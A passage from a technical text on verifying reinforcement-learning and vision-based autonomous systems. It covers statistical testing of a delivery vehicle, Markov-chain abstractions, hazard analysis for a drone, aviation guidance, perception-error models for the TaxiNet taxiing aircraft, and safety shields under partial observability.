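Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle met its requirements in general but not near the obstacle, where it reached its destination too rarely and spent too long in unsafe zones. The vehicle therefore failed verification, and they advised returning to the third stage to revise all three plans. This shows why the verification team needs its own plan, since the internal tests had given no reason to stop.

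The general tests don't show with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the required success rate of at least 60%. It reached its destination in 304 of 500 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 65%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would succeed at least 304 times in about 22% of 500-run batches. The team would have needed 319 successes to reach that level of confidence. The 5,000 runs aren't enough either, because their interval is about 59% to 62%. If the observed rate stayed at 60.4%, the team would need roughly 40,000 runs, by the kind of calculation used for Racetrack, so training a better vehicle would be more practical.

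The evidence for the collision requirement is stronger. There were 27 collisions in 500 runs, which gives an interval of about 4% to 8%, below the limit of 10%. Near the obstacle, however, there were 19 collisions in 250 runs. The observed rate there met the limit, but the interval is about 5% to 12%, so the test didn't establish that the true rate does.

The time in unsafe zones needs a different test, because the requirement limits each mission to 20 steps there and the team reported an average. In the 500 general tests, the vehicle spent a total of 7,755 steps in unsafe zones, so as many as 369 missions could have broken the limit without changing the average. Near the obstacle, the average exceeded 20, so at least one mission must have broken the limit. The simulator can record the total for each mission, so the team could have reported how many totals exceeded 20.

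The evidence near the obstacle is therefore stronger for the unsafe-zone failure than for the success-rate failure. The success rate of 57.6% has an interval of about 51% to 64%, so the true rate could be above 60%, and the difference from the general tests could easily be chance. This result doesn't settle whether the vehicle meets the requirement. The developer has to support that claim in a safety case, so it remains unsupported.

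The first requirement also doesn't specify which missions its probability covers. If it covers all random starts together, the general tests already include starts near the obstacle in the right proportion, and a poor result on those starts alone doesn't violate the requirement. If the vehicle will regularly load goods beside an obstacle, the requirement should apply to those missions separately.

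In the general tests, 169 vehicles neither reached their destination nor collided, so they ran out of energy. These missions get little attention. Successful missions in the internal tests used only 89 of the 250 units of energy on average, which suggests that many of the 169 vehicles got stuck or wandered. The simulator stops counting time when the energy runs out, but a vehicle stranded in an unsafe zone would stay there until somebody collected it, and its goods could be exposed for far longer than the recorded time.

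### Counting flows through a Markov chain

Each state of the verification team's Markov chain records the remaining energy, the distance to the obstacle, the distance to an unsafe zone, and a label m for the vehicle's situation. The label is 0 while the vehicle drives outside an unsafe zone, 1 while it drives inside one, 2 after a collision, and 3 at the destination. The team used 5,000 runs to estimate the probabilities of moving between states, then analysed the chain with the model checker PRISM.

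The printed properties swap two of these labels. The first requires the vehicle to collide (m = 2) with probability at least 0.6, and the second requires it to reach its destination (m = 3) with probability at most 0.1. The published results make sense only if the labels are switched back, so the mistake may be confined to the text. But a model checker evaluates whatever formula it is given, so someone has to check that each formula matches the written requirement.

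A chain estimated from complete runs always reproduces the fraction of those runs that ended in each way, so the chain's 60.4% is not independent support for the 60.8% from the general tests.

To see why, suppose there are N runs. Let n(s) be the total number of visits to state s in all of them, n₀(s) the number of runs that start there, and n(s, s′) the number of moves from s to s′. Every visit to a state where the run continues leads to exactly one move, so the estimated probability of moving from s to s′ is

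$$\hat P(s,s') = \frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)}$$

Now let v(s) be the expected number of visits to s in one run of the estimated chain. A visit to s′ is either the start of a run or the result of a move from another state, so

$$v(s') = \frac{n_0(s')}{N} + \sum_s v(s)\,\hat P(s,s')$$

where the sum covers the states in which a run continues. Try v(s) = n(s)/N, the average number of visits in the recorded runs. The n(s) terms cancel, and the right-hand side becomes

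$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(n_0(s') + \sum_s n(s,s')\Big)$$

The bracket adds the runs that started in s′ to the moves that arrived there. Together these are all the recorded visits to s′, so the expression equals n(s′)/N and the equation holds. The equation has no other solution here. The vehicle loses one unit of energy at each step, so the visits at each energy level follow from the starts and the visits at the level above.

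A run can visit a terminal state at most once, so the expected number of visits to that state is the probability of ending there. By the equation, this probability equals the fraction of recorded runs that ended there. The chain's 60.4% probability of reaching the destination means that 3,020 of the 5,000 runs reached it, and its 5.8% probability of collision means that 290 collided. The expected number of steps in unsafe zones, 17.52, is also the average over these runs, because an expected total depends only on the expected number of visits to each state.

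The result requires the chain to use the recorded frequencies unaltered and start from the same mix of states as the runs, but it doesn't require the states to contain the right information. Even a chain with a single state for "still driving" would give 60.4%. The agreement between the chain and the 500 general tests therefore shows only that two batches of runs had similar results, not whether the chain's states left out something important.

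### Properties that the chain can distort

The chain's states don't include the vehicle's speed, direction or distance to the destination. A vehicle with 50 units of energy left can therefore map to the same state whether it is about to arrive or on the far side of the area.

Suppose 100 recorded runs pass through one such state. Fifty began in open space, and all of them reach their destination. The other fifty began near the obstacle, and 20 of them later collide. Because 20 of the 100 runs collide, the chain gives every run a collision probability of 0.2 from the shared state.

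| Collision probability | Recorded runs | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20% | 20% |
| Runs starting in open space | 0% | 20% |
| Runs starting near the obstacle | 40% | 20% |

The overall figure is right, but both figures for particular starts are wrong. If the vehicle later started near the obstacle more often, the chain would wrongly predict no change in the overall collision rate.

The chain can also give the wrong probability of exceeding a limit on a running total. Suppose that half of the recorded missions spend 15 steps in unsafe zones before the shared state and 15 after it, while the other half spend none. In the chain, what happens after the shared state doesn't depend on what happened before it, so a quarter of missions spend 30 steps in unsafe zones, half spend 15 and a quarter spend none. The average is 15 steps in both cases, but half of the recorded missions exceed 20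 steps, compared with a quarter of those in the chain. A model checker using this chain would therefore underestimate how often the vehicle breaks its second requirement. Adding the running total to the state would fix this calculation.

The same problem affects claims about the order of events, such as the probability that a vehicle enters a zone and later collides. It also affects predictions about a changed system. If engineers add a shield that overrides the network near the obstacle, as Imrie and colleagues suggest they might, vehicles will arrive in the shared state in different proportions, and the old probabilities from that state may no longer apply.

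The verification team could have tested the chain properly with data it already had, by starting the chain from states 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle and comparing the results with the 250 targeted tests. If the chain had predicted about 16 steps in unsafe zones instead of the observed 23.48, the missing information would clearly matter. This problem didn't arise in Racetrack because the model contained the car's complete state.

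### Hazard analysis for a delivery drone

To count failures, someone must decide which ones to look for and under what conditions. The delivery vehicle's team found a weakness because it chose to test starting positions near the obstacle. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic way to make these choices.

Their method adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed to study accidents as control problems rather than chains of component failures. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then examines each control action. An action can be unsafe if the system omits it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late. The analyst then works out why each unsafe action might happen and writes requirements to prevent it.

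In a conventional drone, separate modules handle navigation, stability and obstacle avoidance, so an analyst can examine each one in turn. A learned policy has no such modules, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into phases instead. They trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest as one continuous task, then separately analysed three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In the obstacle avoidance phase, for example, the drone might fail to turn away from a tree, turn when there is no tree, turn too late, or turn too weakly.

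The method includes tests that limit what the drone can observe by adding noise to the sensor readings, blocking up to half of the field of view, and delaying the readings by up to five frames. These tests would show how the policy responds to an obstacle that the sensors can't currently detect or show only in an outdated position. However, the published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees.

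The drone tried to fly around a single tree 20 times at each wind speed. It succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 m/s, 19 times at 4.5 m/s, 11 times at 9 m/s and 8 times at 18 m/s. In still air with a cluster of three trees, it succeeded 18 times. The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The drone turned too weakly or too strongly in the recorded flight paths, which the team traced to too little wind in training.

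The tests don't support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, a breach that the study lists as a hazard. It didn't crash, but the purpose of defining hazards is to identify danger before a loss occurs.

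Dividing the mission into phases also makes the results harder to combine. Each test of obstacle avoidance started at a fixed distance from the tree, but the navigation phase may end with the drone at a different distance, speed or angle. Unlike the certificates in the nine-room building, the drone's tests don't allow for such differences, so multiplying the success rates of the separate phases could give a misleading figure for the whole mission.

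As a remedy, Senczyszyn and colleagues plan further training at increasing wind speeds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they leave the results to future work. They also acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee for an arbitrary neural network. It may miss rare failures, and it assumes that the simulator represents the real world. In a safety case, this kind of hazard analysis can support a claim about which hazards the team considered and how it tested for them, but it can't establish that there are no other hazards.

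### What authorities and professional bodies ask for

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, publishes voluntary guidance called SCSC-153B. It lists objectives that developers of autonomous systems should meet for the software, the surrounding architecture and the whole platform. Developers can choose their own methods, but must provide evidence for each objective or justify giving it less attention.

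The 2022 edition added information on reinforcement learning and reworded one objective. The earlier wording referred to training, test and verification data, which implied supervised learning. The new wording requires a system to tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. The drone encountered such inputs in 9 m/s wind, which its training had not prepared it for, and it failed in 9 of 20 runs. The club notes that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice, even though several projects have applied them.

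The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working towards rules that will cover reinforcement learning. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026), the first issue to include reinforcement learning. The issue also added "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. The consultation closed on 12 August, and on 5 December EASA's document page still listed the paper as a proposal.

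The concept paper isn't binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of its opening chapters, explains that EASA doesn't expect anyone to verify every behaviour of a learning system. In the approach the summary describes, developers state the conditions the system can handle, show that it works within them, and manage the remaining uncertainty. The depth of the evidence depends on how much harm a failure could cause.

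EASA is developing the rules themselves in a separate process, and published a first proposal in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. For now, developers of reinforcement learning systems have guidance on what EASA may require, but no finished rules for that technique.

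In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) nevertheless recommended that authorities ask what a system is for, where its operating limits lie, and what it should not be used for. It also recommended asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. For the delivery vehicle, the 500 random starts cover normal conditions and the 250 starts near the obstacle cover one kind of edge case. Neither set of tests included a broken range sensor, which would be an abnormal condition.

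EASA also wants authorities to ask how an operator will monitor the system after approval for declining performance, unexpected behaviour, and operating data that no longer resemble the training data. A safety case based only on tests before deployment does not cover this monitoring.

### Keeping the argument valid during operation

Bragg and Habli (2018) argued in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that a conventional safety case depends on predictions made during design, which may stop being correct if the system continues to learn in use. They proposed an argument with four parts: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it can't do so, and the fail-safe state is itself safe.

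To support this argument, an operator has to monitor the system for signs of danger before an accident. Accident counts come too late for this, and Bragg and Habli contrast them with "leading indicators", which show that the system is moving towards an unsafe state. For the delivery vehicle, these could include a shrinking distance to the obstacle or a total of 15 steps in unsafe zones. The network doesn't receive that total, but a separate monitor could track it.

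The delivery vehicle doesn't learn after deployment, so its 500 general tests remain valid evidence about its policy as long as conditions stay the same. Retraining the vehicle or moving it to a site with two obstacles would make the tests out of date, because they were run on a different policy or in a different environment. Under AMLAS-RL, the team repeats the relevant stages after either change. Bragg and Habli consider letting a learning system update its own safety case, and so contribute to the argument that it is safe, but they call the idea highly contentious.

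Their proposal is an outline, and they leave the evidence for its four claims to later work. The fail-safe claim would be hard to support even for this small vehicle. Stopping would usually prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle, but a vehicle that stops in an unsafe zone leaves its goods exposed. The operator would need evidence that the monitor reacts early enough for the vehicle to leave the zone before stopping, and that the vehicle has enough energy left to do so.

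## An aircraft steered along a taxiway by camera: modelling what perception gets wrong

The delivery vehicle had sensors that measured distance directly. A system with a camera has to estimate its position from an image, and its errors depend on light, weather and shadows. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft on the ground, has become a common test case for this problem. A camera on the right wing photographs the surface ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance left or right of the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the line.

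A simple handwritten controller then steers. In the version that Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, tested, the steering angle is

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

where p is the cross-track error in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing 10 degrees further away, the controller steers about 8 degrees back towards the line.

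When a reinforcement learning policy that acts on images fails, it may have misjudged the situation or chosen a bad action. TaxiNet can also misjudge what it sees, and it isolates this problem because its controller was not trained. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues separated the two causes of failure in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They ran TaxiNet about 4,000 times in a flight simulator, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. When they repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met its requirement every time.

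### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

Nobody can write down a formula for every image a camera might take. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore left the camera and the network out of their model and put a table of the network's errors in their place. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the cross-track error, up to 8 metres either side, into five ranges and the heading error, up to 35 degrees either side, into three. This gives 15 states. An aircraft that passes either limit enters an error state.
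2. Run the network on labelled images, here 11,108 of them, and count how often it places each true range in each estimated range. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
3. Divide each row by its total to turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Add the controller, which chooses left, right or straight ahead, and a model of how each command moves the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain.
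5. Use a model checker to compute the probability of reaching an error state within a given number of steps.

The matrix for heading shows that the network was much better at recognising a left heading than a right one:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
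| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.266, the controller turns right, usually because the network has estimated a left heading. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right. With probability 0.037, the controller turns right again, which takes the heading past the limit. The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

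### A check on each image, and confidence in the result

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that looks for patterns of activity inside the network that had accompanied large errors on other images. If it finds one, the system discards the image and takes another. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. The published matrices give these probabilities for the first three steps:

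| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Heading passes 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The check roughly halves both risks, but they are still high for three steps, and they grow as the aircraft continues.

Each entry in the matrix is an estimate from a limited number of images. Of the 1,972 images with a right heading, the network classified 211 as left, so the 95% confidence interval for that 10.7% entry is about 9.3% to 12.1%. A program called FACT uses such intervals to bound the failure probability. It writes the probability as a formula in the unknown entries, then finds the formula's lowest and highest values when each entry stays within its interval. For the two right turns above, allowing for error in the four main entries at once widens the 1% estimate to a range of about 0.7% to 1.3%.

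FACT couldn't get beyond three steps in two hours, although the ordinary calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. To get that far, the team left out errors that never occurred in the data. This made little difference in the one small case they compared, but it could matter for a claim about rare failures. For instance, none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway led to an estimate that the aircraft was on the right, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.75%.

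### Errors that last for a whole run

The Markov chain draws a new perception error at every step, using only the aircraft's current state. An error at one step therefore doesn't make an error at the next step more likely, unless it moves the aircraft to a different state. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. In a real run, successive images share the same light, just as the robot's floor stayed wet or dry for a whole run.

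Suppose 10% of runs take place in the dark. The network misjudges half of the images in the dark and 5% in the light, whatever the aircraft's position. The pooled error rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Now suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five errors in a row. The probability that the first five images all produce errors is

$$0.1 \times 0.5^5 + 0.9 \times 0.05^5 \approx 0.0031$$

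If the errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.095⁵, or 0.0000077. The pooled calculation uses the correct error rate but understates the risk by a factor of about 400, because an error is evidence of darkness, and further errors are more likely in the dark. After one error, the probability of a second is 29%, and after four, the probability of a fifth is 50%.

Confidence intervals don't solve this. With 10,000 independently sampled images, the interval for the pooled rate is about 8.9% to 10.1%, and even its upper end gives a probability of only 0.00001 for five errors in a row.

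Fremont and colleagues found several such lasting causes. TaxiNet consistently failed to track the line in the early morning. On clear afternoons, its performance varied sharply as the aircraft's own shadow moved through the picture, and this variation stopped when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft also veered off at an intersection where another runway interrupted the markings. The 15 states include none of these conditions, nor the distance along the runway. Retraining on more varied images reduced the share of runs that left the runway from 9.1% to 3.9%, and to 0.6% when the training set was more evenly spread, but the aircraft still failed at the intersection.

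The run-time check has the same weakness. It rejects 17.9% of images, and the system stops after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about one in 30 million. But if a shadow caused the first rejection, it will probably still be there in the next nine images.

Testing complete runs avoids the problem within a run, because each run has its own lighting, which stays the same throughout. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues ran their simulator 381 times in two hours. The aircraft failed their requirement that it be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres with probability at least 0.9. However, they disturbed the images by adding random noise to each one, so this test didn't include a lasting cause of error either.

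The runs must also be independent. Suppose one test session in ten is dark, and the aircraft fails only in the dark. A team that makes all 2,995 runs in a single session has a 90% chance of testing in a bright one. It would then see no failures and conclude, supposedly with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%, however often the aircraft fails in the dark. The team would need 29 separate sessions for a 95% chance of including a dark one.

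### Separate matrices for bright and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and builds a confusion matrix for each. The network's accuracy for heading was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. The matrices also cover position and heading together, whereas the 2023 model treated errors in the two as independent.

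They analysed taxiing in stages of 20 steps, each entirely bright or entirely dark. A vector b contains the probability of failing during the stage from each starting state. A matrix A contains the probability of finishing the stage safely in each state. If x is the distribution of starting states, the probability of failing in a first stage or a second one is

$$x\,b_1 + x A_1 b_2$$

so the program can analyse each kind of stage once and reuse the results for any sequence. For an aircraft at least 90% likely to start on the centre line and heading straight, the worst-case results were:

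| First stage, then second stage | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled matrix throughout | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright run and far too low for a dark one, but it is close to the average. The published accuracies imply that about 43% of the images were bright, so if every run stayed bright or dark throughout, the average risk would be at most 33%. Clustering changes the average little here because errors are common and two or three can be enough for a failure. It changes the average far more in the five-error example, where errors are much rarer and the aircraft survives several.

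When the order of bright and dark stages is unknown, a further rule bounds the probability of failure for every order. The analyst looks for a condition on the distribution of starting states. From any distribution that meets it, each kind of stage must fail with probability at most ε, and the distribution of states after a safe stage must meet the condition again. The probability of failure over k stages is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet in any sequence of bright and dark stages, Watson and colleagues found such a condition with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two stages and 84% for five. They warn against taking the absolute values literally because the model of the aircraft is so simple.

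The method depends on someone identifying the right conditions and collecting images for each. Within a stage, it again assumes that errors are independent given the aircraft's state. If "dark" covers both early mornings and heavy cloud, and the network handles one much worse than the other, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

### Perception that may report anything

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same Boeing network without using error probabilities in its safety proof. It first confirms that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. It then makes perception nondeterministic, so that any estimate can occur at any time, and works backwards from the error states to find every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. This set is called the weakest assumption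 because it excludes only sequences that could lead to an error state.

The version of the model described in detail has three ranges for position and three for heading. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take its heading past the limit, so it has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left. One is correct, and the other two, "on the line, heading right" and "right of the line, heading straight", are wrong but harmless. A developer can use lists of acceptable estimates like these to train and test the network for harmful errors without penalising harmless ones.

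The assumption can also serve as a run-time monitor that stops the aircraft when an estimate would lead to danger. The monitor for this model has only seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. It can track the aircraft's true position without relying on the camera because the starting position is known and every command in the model has exactly one effect. A real aircraft would move less predictably, so after some distance the monitor's record of the aircraft's position could also be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

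The monitor may also stop the aircraft often. With the paper's error probabilities, it would stop the aircraft within the first two decisions in about 7.7% of runs. Over longer runs the probability of a stop approaches 1, although more slowly for a more accurate network. These stopping rates assume that errors are independent. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, so a run in the dark would produce more stops, but the aircraft would remain safe as long as stopping is safe.

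| Model of perception | Guarantee | Data needed | If darkness lasts for a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled matrix | Probability of failure, averaged over conditions | Labelled images in the mixture expected in use | The result may be far too low |
| Separate matrices | Probability for a known sequence of conditions, or a bound for any order | Labelled images for every condition and state | Covered, if "dark" is one of the conditions |
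| Any estimate possible | No failure while the monitor is working, if the aircraft moves as modelled | None for the guarantee, but images to predict how often the monitor stops the aircraft | Still safe, but with more stops |

### Bounds between the average and the worst case

Some newer methods allow perception to vary within limits. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into ranges, computed a confidence interval for the detection rate in each, and built an interval MDP from these intervals.

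The method also widens each interval to account for changes in detection probability within a range of distances. In a synthetic test, the detection probability is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. An analyst who treats that range as one state will measure about 50%, however much data they collect. The method therefore fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens each interval by the change in the curve across the range. With this step, the calculated limits contained the true safety probability at every range width tested, whereas without it they did so only when the ranges were very narrow. The proof assumes that the true detection rate changes no more within a range than the fitted curve does. The intervals still come from pooled data, so they may not include the error rate on a dark day.

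Other methods assume the perception error stays within a bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes whether any errors within the bound could force the aircraft off the runway. The taxiing controller was safe from its starting position with bounds wide enough to include 99.68% of the network's errors. If errors were independent, about 27% of runs with 100 images would still include at least one error outside the bounds, though that might not be enough to make the aircraft leave the runway. If the large errors cluster, fewer runs are affected, but each of those runs contains more of them.

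Conformal prediction provides such a bound with a guarantee. An analyst measures the network's error on a set of calibration images and sorts the errors by size. With 999 images, the error on a new image exceeds the 990th smallest with probability at most 1%, if the new image comes from the same source as the others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal bounds that vary with the system's state. It treats each estimate as the true value plus an error, so the safety proof needs only a bound on the error, not a model of the camera.

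A run contains many images, so the 1% has to be divided among them, like the allowance for error on the Racetrack map. For 100 images, this requires at least 9,999 calibration images. The division doesn't assume independence, so it remains valid when darkness lasts across many images. But the calibration images have to match those seen in operation. A dataset with the same mixture of light at every position probably wouldn't match, because the aircraft probably drifts from the line more often in dark runs, so images from the edge of the taxiway would be dark more often in operation than in the dataset.

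Calibrating on complete runs deals with both problems. The analyst records only the largest error in each run. With 99 independent runs, there is at least a 99% probability that the largest error in a new run is below the largest recorded error, if the new run uses the same controller and comes from the same mixture of conditions.

This evidence can come from recorded trajectories but not from isolated images. Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) released 120 trajectories from Ohio University Airport, along with 10,000 separate images, in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*. Their system uses successive images to update a belief about the aircraft's position, then adjusts the stated uncertainty to match the errors observed. This adjustment matters when errors persist from one image to the next. In the heading matrix above, an estimate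 of "left" is nine times as likely for a left heading as for a right one. A belief update that treats two such estimates as independent multiplies the odds of a left heading by about 80, but if the same shadow caused both, the second adds almost no information.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning on images

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies an interval model of perception to a learned policy for Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses this estimate and the car's true speed to choose which way to push the car.

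Their guarantee gives a minimum probability that the car succeeds and a level of confidence, based on the data, that this minimum holds. Before using the system in a new environment, the team collects fresh runs there and computes, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. This check would detect a move from bright to dark conditions if the move changed the error rates enough.

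The values for individual states are hard to combine into one. Peper and colleagues recommend taking the median, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the median can be high even if the new error rates lie outside the intervals in nearly half the states, including the most dangerous ones. Taking the lowest value is stricter but still too optimistic, because all the states have to fit the old model at once.

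*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a car whose braking policy was trained by reinforcement learning. The policy receives the car's speed and a distance estimated from camera images, and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The paper compares its approach with earlier work that replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces artificial images for a given state. A verifier can then check the system for every image the generator can produce, without assuming that errors are independent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses a taxiing benchmark of this kind. It joins the generator and the controller into one network with four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the image. These two numbers are unlikely to capture every shadow,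 cloud and runway intersection, and a proof about generated images doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce.

All these learned policies receive an estimate of position or distance, which an analyst can compare with the truth. A policy that goes directly from image to action provides no such estimate. If it has no memory, the analyst can instead count how often it chooses each action in each true state and build the Markov chain from those counts. The counts would still combine bright and dark runs unless the analyst separated them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describe shields that use models of perception error to restrict an agent's actions while the system is running.

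## Agents in grid worlds with a limited view: shields that act on what might be true

The taxiing aircraft's controller was complete before anyone tested it. A reinforcement learning program also acts while it is still learning, and it tries many actions at random, so it usually fails many times before it learns not to. Those failures are harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. A shield can prevent such failures, both during and after training, by removing dangerous actions before the program chooses one.

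When the state is visible, a computer can build a shield by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks each state where every action could lead to an unsafe or already marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe or marked state. The agent has to know which state it is in to use the shield, because an action that is safe in one state may be unsafe in another that looks the same.

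### A corridor with a hidden obstacle

Suppose a robot has to drive through a corridor, and an obstacle around a bend blocks either the left or the right side. At the entrance, the robot can *scan*, which uses a mirror to show which side is blocked, or *advance* to the bend. At the bend, it can't scan or turn back and has to *pass left* or *pass right*.

A shield can be unsafe even if it allows only actions that the ordinary shield would allow in every state that is still possible. At the entrance, the ordinary shield allows advancing wherever the obstacle is, because a robot that knew the obstacle's side could then pass safely on the other side. But our robot would reach the bend without knowing the side, and it would have no safe action left.

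Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, avoid this trap by working with belief supports instead of single states. After each action a and reading z, their program updates the support B to

$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}$$

A support is winning if some policy that starts from it reaches the target with probability 1 and enters an unsafe state with probability 0. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is also winning. For the corridor, this gives the following results (the rows for an obstacle on the right mirror those for the left):

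| What the robot knows | Action | What can follow | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the entrance, side unknown | Scan | At the entrance, side known | Yes |
| At the entrance, side unknown | Advance | At the bend, side unknown | No |
| At the entrance, obstacle on the left | Advance | At the bend, obstacle on the left | Yes |
| At the bend, obstacle on the left | Pass right | Far end | Yes |
| At the bend, obstacle on the left | Pass left | Collision | No |
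| At the bend, side unknown | Pass on either side | Far end or collision | No |

An agent at the bend that doesn't know the side is in a losing position, because either action could cause a collision. The agent therefore can't advance until it has scanned.

The shield alone can't ensure that the robot reaches the target, because a robot that already knows which side the obstacle is on could keep scanning forever. Carr and colleagues therefore also require the policy to be fair, which means that in any situation that keeps recurring, it keeps trying every allowed action. A policy that chooses at random among all allowed actions is fair and reaches the target with probability 1.

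This guarantee sets no time limit for reaching the target. If half of all scans are unclear, the robot needs two scans on average to get a clear one, and one robot in 1,024 gets ten unclear scans in a row. An endless series of unclear scans is conceivable but has probability zero, so researchers call the target "almost surely" reachable.

### Why the probabilities don't matter

The shield needs only the list of possible moves and readings that the program already uses to update the support, not their probabilities. A clear scan comes eventually whether its probability is 0.5 or 0.01, and advancing without a scan could cause a collision even if the obstacle is on the left in 99.9% of runs rather than half.

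The list must be complete. Suppose the model leaves out the possibility that somebody pushes the obstacle across the corridor after the scan. If the robot sees the obstacle on the left and somebody then moves it to the right, the shield allows the robot to pass on the right, where it hits the obstacle. Later readings sometimes expose such a mistake. If a second scan shows the obstacle on the right, no state in the model fits both scans and the support becomes empty, which an operator could treat as an alarm. But the robot may hit the obstacle before the second scan.

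Extra moves in the model do less harm. They can make the shield stricter, but it still keeps the agent out of unsafe states. They can also break the guarantee of reaching the target. If the model lists clear scans as possible but the mirror is missing, the robot will scan forever. (The paper's text introducing this result states the condition backwards, requiring every modelled transition to be real, but its formal definition is correct.) Testing alone can't establish that the model's list of moves is complete, because a move that never occurred in testing may still be possible.

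### The cost of finding the winning supports

If n states look alike, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports among them, so 30 such states have about 1.07 billion. Carr and colleagues compute the winning supports with a program by Junges, Jansen and Seshia, who note in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) that deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete. Exponential time is enough to solve the problem, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. A winning policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states. Deciding whether a support is winning is still easier than deciding whether some policy keeps the risk below 1%, which is undecidable in general.

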